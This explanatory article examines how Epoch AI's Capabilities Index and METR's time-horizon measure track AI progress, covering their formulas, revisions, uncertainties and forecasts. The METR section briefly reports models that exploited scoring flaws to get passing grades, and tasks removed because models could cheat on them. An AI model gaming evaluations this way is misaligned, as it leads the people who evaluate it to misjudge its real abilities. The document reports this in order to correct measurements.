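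Ho also gives a reason to doubt that such a rate held for long. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and progress at 10× a year would make the newer methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data, scale-dependent innovations and a recent acceleration could each explain part of this discrepancy. Ho warns that the guess might change from day to day, and gives an 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year. Over three years, those rates compound to gains of 8-fold and 125,000-fold.

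## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* bases its estimates of 6× and 20× a year on a capability score for each model. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of that score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own internal version.

Google DeepMind paid for the founding paper, and two of the paper's five authors work there. This is a possible conflict of interest because the index ranks Google's models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product, and Epoch AI holds all rights to it. The code is public, so outsiders can check the ranking.

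### A curve for each benchmark

In item response theory, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. ECI uses the same kind of equation but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. As C rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, passing 50% when C equals D and then approaching 100%.

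The slope determines how quickly scores change around the 50% point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
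| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. For a score to rise from 20% to 80%, α × (C − D) has to rise by 2 × ln(4), or 2.77. Dividing that by the slope gives 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145, but WeirdML is informative over a wider range. A model at 120 would score about 12% on WeirdML and less than 1% on ARC-AGI, so its ARC-AGI score would be hard to tell apart from that of a much weaker model.

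### Comparing models that never took the same test

The index can compare two models that took different tests by using a third model that took both. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard test, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model is about 20 points above the easy test's difficulty, because ln(0.88/0.12) / 0.1 is about 20, and about 20 points below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore about 40 points more difficult than the easy one. A model that scores 50% on a test has a capability equal to the test's difficulty, so the new model is about 40 points above the old one.

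This comparison depends entirely on the third model. If its developer had trained it specially for the hard test and it had scored 27% instead of 12%, the estimated distance between the old and new models would shrink to 30 points, even though neither had changed. Real comparisons are less fragile because many models connect most tests. They also need those extra models because the slopes are unknown and must be estimated from the same data.

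The founding paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations, or about seven scores per model. The team used these scores to estimate 253 separate values, about one for every five scores. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, where the set-up often differed between models. The team left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because including them led to more surprisingly high or low capability estimates.

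An index that averages scores, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is easier to understand than ECI. But it requires every model to take every test, and the publisher has to replace tests as they saturate. If a model scores 90% on one test and 10% on another, its average is 50%. If the publisher replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 20%, the average falls to 15% although the model is the same. Each replacement starts a new scale, and older models have to take the new tests to stay comparable. ECI can include a harder test without this break because the fit gives the test a higher difficulty.

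The index treats each benchmark as one question, so it uses only a model's average score on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without adding information. The current list contains both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, so a skill's weight depends partly on how many separate tests people have published for it.

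### Why the scale needs anchors

The formula depends only on the product α × (C − D). Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The data therefore can't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so researchers have to choose both. The founding paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

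For the public index, Epoch AI fixed two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the 0.84 units between them become 20 points, one unit is worth about 24 points and GPT-4 scores about 125. Ratios on this scale are meaningless because they depend on the anchor values chosen, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive.

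The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no error bars by construction, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Any error in the estimated distance between the anchors has a larger effect on the scores of models far beyond them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 24 points above GPT-5 and more than the distance between the anchors. If the true gap between the anchors were 10% larger than estimated, Claude Fable 5.2's score would be about two points lower.

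### How the index has changed

| | Founding paper (2025) | Index in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38 | 59 |
| Models | 179 | 264 |
| Reasoning settings | Scored separately | Best result on each benchmark |
| Fixed points | WinoGrande's difficulty and slope | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| Fitting method | Least squares | Bayesian model |
| Error bars | Change that raises the fitting error by 5% | 90% credible interval |

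Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 13 tests that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 with scores reported by developers. The newer entries include harder and more realistic tests, such as the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result can slightly change a model's score even when that model's own data are the same. As an outside check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its scores with the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. Epoch AI has since added time horizons to the index's inputs, so any later agreement between the two measures is partly due to shared data.

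Epoch AI also rescales the raw scores, because the curve it fits to them runs from 0 to 100%. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 25% becomes 0. The first version of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. This made 57% the highest possible score, so a score of 40% now counts as 70%. Without this correction, the errors would inflate the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

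Many models have settings for how long they think before answering. Earlier Epoch AI data had a separate ECI for each setting, such as 142.0 for GPT-5 mini at medium effort. The index now combines the settings by taking a model's highest score on each benchmark. The ECI therefore reflects the model at its best, which may cost far more than ordinary use.

The change can also move scores for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. Suppose a model is equally good at five settings, and each measured score has a random error of 2 percentage points. The best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while the score of a model with only one setting has no such upward bias. The anchor also changed, because GPT-5's 150 originally referred to its medium setting. If GPT-5's best scores are higher than its medium-setting scores, the 20 points between the anchors now cover a larger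 difference, and other models move closer to 130 unless their own scores rose too.

The original least-squares method chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. It gave a single estimate of each model's capability. To draw error bars, the team measured how far it could move that estimate before the fitting error rose by 5%. These bars show how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but not the probability that the true value lies within them.

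In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) give two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly. The new method generates thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of its values. To compare two models, researchers can count how many of the sets put the first ahead of the second. This is more informative than checking whether the two intervals overlap, because uncertainty about a benchmark can move both models up or down together.

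The Bayesian version also changes how much each result counts. Least squares treats a five-point error in the same way on every test. The new version estimates a noise level s for each benchmark and assumes that scores vary less near 0 and 100%:

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the expected score. If s is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% but only 4.4 points at 95%. Results from less noisy benchmarks therefore have more influence, as do deviations from an expected score near 0% or 100%.

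Epoch AI models this noise with a beta distribution, which can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so it records them as 0.1% and 99.9%. Thirteen days after the new version's release, Tim H (2026) criticised it in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A different cutoff can change the estimates even when the benchmark results are the same, because a score y affects the fit through ln(y / (1 − y)), which is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. Under least squares the choice of cutoff would have made almost no difference, because 99.9% and 99.99% are less than a tenth of a point apart.

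A new entry rule avoids some of the problems with extreme scores. To be included, a model now needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%, where the curves are steep enough to be informative. But the index still uses a qualifying model's other scores, including any perfect ones.

The score intervals in Epoch AI's data on record-setting models are several points wide. OpenAI's o1-mini scores 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and o1 scores 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, those widths equal about four months and two and a half months of progress. The index can separate models released a year apart, but it does not reliably show which of two models released in the same month is better.

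### Whether capability is one number

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so it assumes that a model that does better on one test will tend to do better on the others. Benchmark results fit this assumption fairly well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. In the founding paper, the formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

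Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component gave positive weights to all the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variation, which supports the idea of a general capability. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave high weights to tests in which models operate software and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems.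 The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

The principal component analysis may overstate how much the tests have in common. It requires a complete table, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the results of the five most similar models. This makes models with similar scores on some tests look similar on the others too.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto had already applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores in 2024, aiming to predict language models' performance without expensive training experiments. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they reduced the scores to a few components that, within certain model families, rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. ECI gives each model a single score instead of several components, but it works even when many benchmark scores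 are missing, and it also estimates each benchmark's difficulty.

A dominant first component doesn't explain why scores rise together, and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. The benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

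Later results are consistent with some specialisation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general index with versions built from tests in a single field. Claude models have scored above their general level on software engineering in most generations. They have scored below it on mathematics, though Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it. For a buyer who needs a model for mathematics or software, the index for that field is therefore a better guide than the general one.

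The assumption of a single ability fails more clearly when people are ranked alongside models. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but score close to chance on the GPQA science questions, and many models show the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. A 2026 extension of the index therefore added human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts, and gave each test-taker four ability scores. These abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests.

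This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did, but the data were too sparse to identify the four abilities on their own. Scores existed for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the researchers assumed, among other things, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The results are good evidence that a single ability leaves something out, but only weak evidence that there are exactly four.

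### Whether a point is worth the same everywhere

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark (the score divided by 100% minus the score) by the same factor wherever on the scale it starts. That factor is about 2.2 (e^0.8) on WeirdML and about 8 (e^2.1) on ARC-AGI.

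The equal steps come from the choice to fit every benchmark with an S-shaped curve of the same basic form. The founding paper also tried straight lines that stop at 0 and 100%. These explained 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 86% for the S-curves, and the two predicted held-out results about equally well. But the choice between them changes the measured size of improvements. Going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on a straight line, but three times as much on the S-curve.

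Such differences partly average out when a model is tested on many benchmarks of varying difficulty, so the order of the models should hardly change. They matter more for claims about the pace of progress, which require not only a correct order but also that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in capability. On a scale stretched at the top and compressed at the bottom, steady progress would look like acceleration. The data rule out such a scale only if the curves have the same form on every benchmark.

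The newest tests add uncertainty at the top of the scale. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a large difference in capability barely changes the score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its difficulty estimates for these tests may be too high as a result.

Changing the mix of tests can also make the pace of progress appear to change. Many benchmarks published since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models improved most. Adding these tests shifts the index toward those skills, so some of the acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year could come from the tests rather than the models. The founding paper estimates that the pace changed in April 2024, several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so their release can't be the whole explanation either.

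Epoch AI replies to part of this objection by distinguishing capability from its consequences, which need not be linear even if the index is. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. This answers people who read economic effects directly off the index, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability. Showing that would require an independent measure of capability, and none exists.

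### Whether the tests favour what developers train for

Developers can train models for well-known benchmarks and choose which results to publish. The founding paper tested for this by separating benchmarks for which a leading developer had reported a score from those for which none had. To keep the difficulty similar, it used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine with a reported score and ten without. It then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group.

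Models scored 0.12 units higher on the tests that developers report, which is about 3 points on the public scale, or two and a half months of progress. The team compared this gap with the gaps they got by dividing the tests at random, and found that it could easily be due to chance (the average p-value was 0.22).

But with so few tests, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. It also measures only the difference between the two groups. If developers train on exam-like problems in general, scores in both groups will rise together, and the comparison will show no difference even if the models are no better at ordinary work.

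Removing benchmarks at random made little difference to the overall trend. Across 100 selections, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two tests, although random removal can't correct a bias that most of the tests share.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results. To address this, it runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are good. In the current index, scores reported by developers come mainly from older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting is a bigger concern for early models than for the latest ones. Epoch AI also acknowledges that training for benchmarks can inflate a model's score. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight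 models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff, according to a summary in its *Publications*. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, although those two had the highest ECI scores of any model. The index ranked them above earlier models but did not measure how much of a person's job they could do.

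## METR's time horizon: capability measured in hours of human work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. This unit is more familiar than an ECI score such as 174, which has no meaning outside the index. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It introduced this "time horizon" in a March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues and has changed the tasks behind it twice since.

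### From human times to a horizon

The original 170 tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. In one of the longer tasks, a programmer spends about eight hours speeding up a Python trading tool by writing custom code for graphics chips (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

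METR hires people to attempt most of the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the models and try to finish as quickly as possible. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a 4-hour task, because the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is 4. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

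Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems could be split among 1,000 people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

The model attempts every task six times, inside a program that lets it use tools, and software grades the results. Staff then look for runs in which the model got a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those grades. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of human time. It can be written as:

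chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. The curve has the same S shape as ECI's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how the curve works. On the original tasks its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that its horizon for 80% success was only 25 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137 / 25)^k = 4, which gives k = 0.81. The rest of the curve follows from these numbers:

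| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

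### The seven-month trend and version 1.1

In the March 2025 paper, the horizons of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 could manage tasks that take people about two seconds, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o1 could manage ones that take about 40 minutes. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply, but steady doubling fitted the data much better.

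In January 2026, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks on which a model could easily cheat. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one under the old version.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
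| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (−35%) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes (−57%) |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (+29%) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (+55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (+11%) |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
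| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Among later models, estimates fell for the older ones and rose for the newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart, the time horizon rose 26-fold under version 1.0 and 61-fold under version 1.1. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone is 6.2 months under version 1.0 and 4.9 months under version 1.1.

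METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, but this had little to do with the change. When it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, the horizons did not shift in a consistent direction: GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, the three models it compared had almost the same horizons with either program.

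### Why new tasks change the trend

Human time captures only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Suppose METR adds several tasks that take a person five minutes but involve something early models did badly. GPT-4 fails them and its horizon falls, while GPT-5 solves them and its horizon barely moves. If METR also adds some eight-hour tasks that are easier for models than their length suggests, GPT-5's horizon rises and GPT-4's stays the same. Both additions increase the measured rate of progress between the two models, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

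METR thinks something like this happened, because it chose the new tasks without a fixed rule about which kinds to include. It considers the new set better but accepts that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two-thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 were already in version 1.0.

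Shortening the doubling time from 109 days to 89 raises yearly growth from tenfold to 17-fold. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* took the update as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024, which METR's original report had suggested from only six data points. But the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, so the case for a speed-up doesn't depend on the new tasks, which mainly changed the estimate of its size.

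METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and got better predictions of which tasks models would solve. The relationship was close to linear over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

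The leading models crossed most of that flat stretch as they went from GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, to o1, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 may therefore have required less improvement than the chart suggests. The flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the leading models' horizons were already above it.

### When models solve the longest tasks

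To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Lee explains that saturation therefore looks different here than on an ordinary benchmark. The horizon keeps rising, but its upper limit becomes very uncertain because few tasks are left that the model can't do.

Doubling the number of long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for a while. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval was 4.4 times the central estimate under version 1.0 and 2.3 times under version 1.1. But the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, that is almost eleven months of progress,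 whereas Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours, as he remembered it, to 8 or 20. In May 2026 METR listed the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

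As with ECI, two models can differ clearly even if their intervals overlap, because a different choice of tasks would often move both in the same direction. Near the top of the range, though, the models solve nearly every task, and too few tasks remain to separate them.

By the summer METR had stopped relying on the horizon to assess the most capable models. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from a small amount of information that Anthropic supplied. The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September depended far more on the developer than the original measure did. METR (2026) drew mainly on material from Anthropic: answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR ran only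 a few tasks itself. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Experienced programmers might also have to spend several weeks away from their jobs to take part. Cotra, who works at METR, doubted in March that colleagues could build enough similar tasks to measure the best models through the end of 2026.

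### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Alongside the time horizon, it uses another index, MCI, which has its own statistical model. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

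The leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The report named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days), or a tenfold rise each year. This is much faster than the original seven months, but slightly slower than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for the period since 2024. The update therefore supports continued fast growth but gives no sign of further acceleration. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed again.

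METR reported a doubling every seven months for the original chart, but Newsroom America and Faisal both say the chart showed a doubling every four months. Four months is close to the 131 days that version 1.1 gives for the period since 2023.

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 worked on an open-ended research task and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

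A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. Nobody can check a new research direction that way, and its value may take months to become clear. But the evidence so far covers only a few tasks, and because the models produced no useful designs, it can't show whether they are getting closer to one. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the results and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

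### Uncertain human times

Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 have measured human times, one fewer than in version 1.0, and the other 26 have estimates. The long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, and an estimate that is double the true time makes a model that solves the task look more capable than it is.

Measured times have problems too. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in 4 hours and four others abandon still counts as a 4-hour task. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR itself points to an error in the other direction, since the people it hires are new to the project and take longer than someone who works on it every day. It recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as 2 hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

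*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) worked out how far such errors could change the results. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

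The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that varies with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned better programmers to the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would look too short, and METR would be underestimating recent growth. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect.

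### Fifty per cent, 80% and higher

METR's headline time horizon is set at 50% success, a rate few employers would accept from a worker. The tasks a model can complete reliably are much shorter. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%, and extrapolating its curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds.

METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% reliability have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. This supports the trend, but the length of the horizon still depends heavily on how much reliability a user needs. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If faulty scoring failed correct answers on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

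### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can grade. Most jobs involve other people, changing goals and results that are harder to score, so METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. Its original paper found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

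METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. No single figure can therefore describe how long a task AI can do, and the published one applies to well-specified technical work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For the same models, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable model at the start of September 2026, the ECI-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios for that estimate imply about 12 minutes on OpenAI's work and 9 minutes on Google's.

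The ratios are less precise than they look. The long horizons are extrapolated from another index, because METR could no longer measure such models directly. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon much shorter. Still, these errors would have to be very large to remove a gap of more than thirtyfold, and its direction agrees with METR's own findings on messy work.

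METR has also begun to measure how much AI speeds up the people who work with it. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method needs no estimate of how long the task would take an unaided person, and it doesn't saturate as soon as a model can do the whole task. But the pilot used only one task, and it was again the kind that models do best, because a computer can time a program exactly.

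## How well the trends predicted later models

METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but results from 2024 models suggested it might be every four months. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released in February 2025 and had a horizon of about one hour. After a year, that would grow to about 3 hours at the slower rate or 8 hours at the faster one.

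The table applies both rates to the release dates of three later models:

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast at 7 months | Forecast at 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours (version 1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours (version 1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (version 1.1) |

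Opus 4.5 landed almost exactly on the faster line, but its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes both forecasts. METR (2026) stressed that it means such error bars literally. The result for Opus 4.6 was clearer. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as the news site Aigazine reported. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which changed the estimate to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the interval to 5.3 to 66 hours. Both intervals exclude the seven-month forecast and include the four-month one.

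The trend with a seven-month doubling time predicted values about two doublings too low after less than a year. The four-month trend was much closer, but to use it in March 2025, a forecaster would have had to trust a rate based on about six models over one based on six years of data.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, a trend that would bring them to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later. In March, Cotra wrote that after ten more months of progress, agents were very unlikely to still be failing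 half of all 24-hour tasks.

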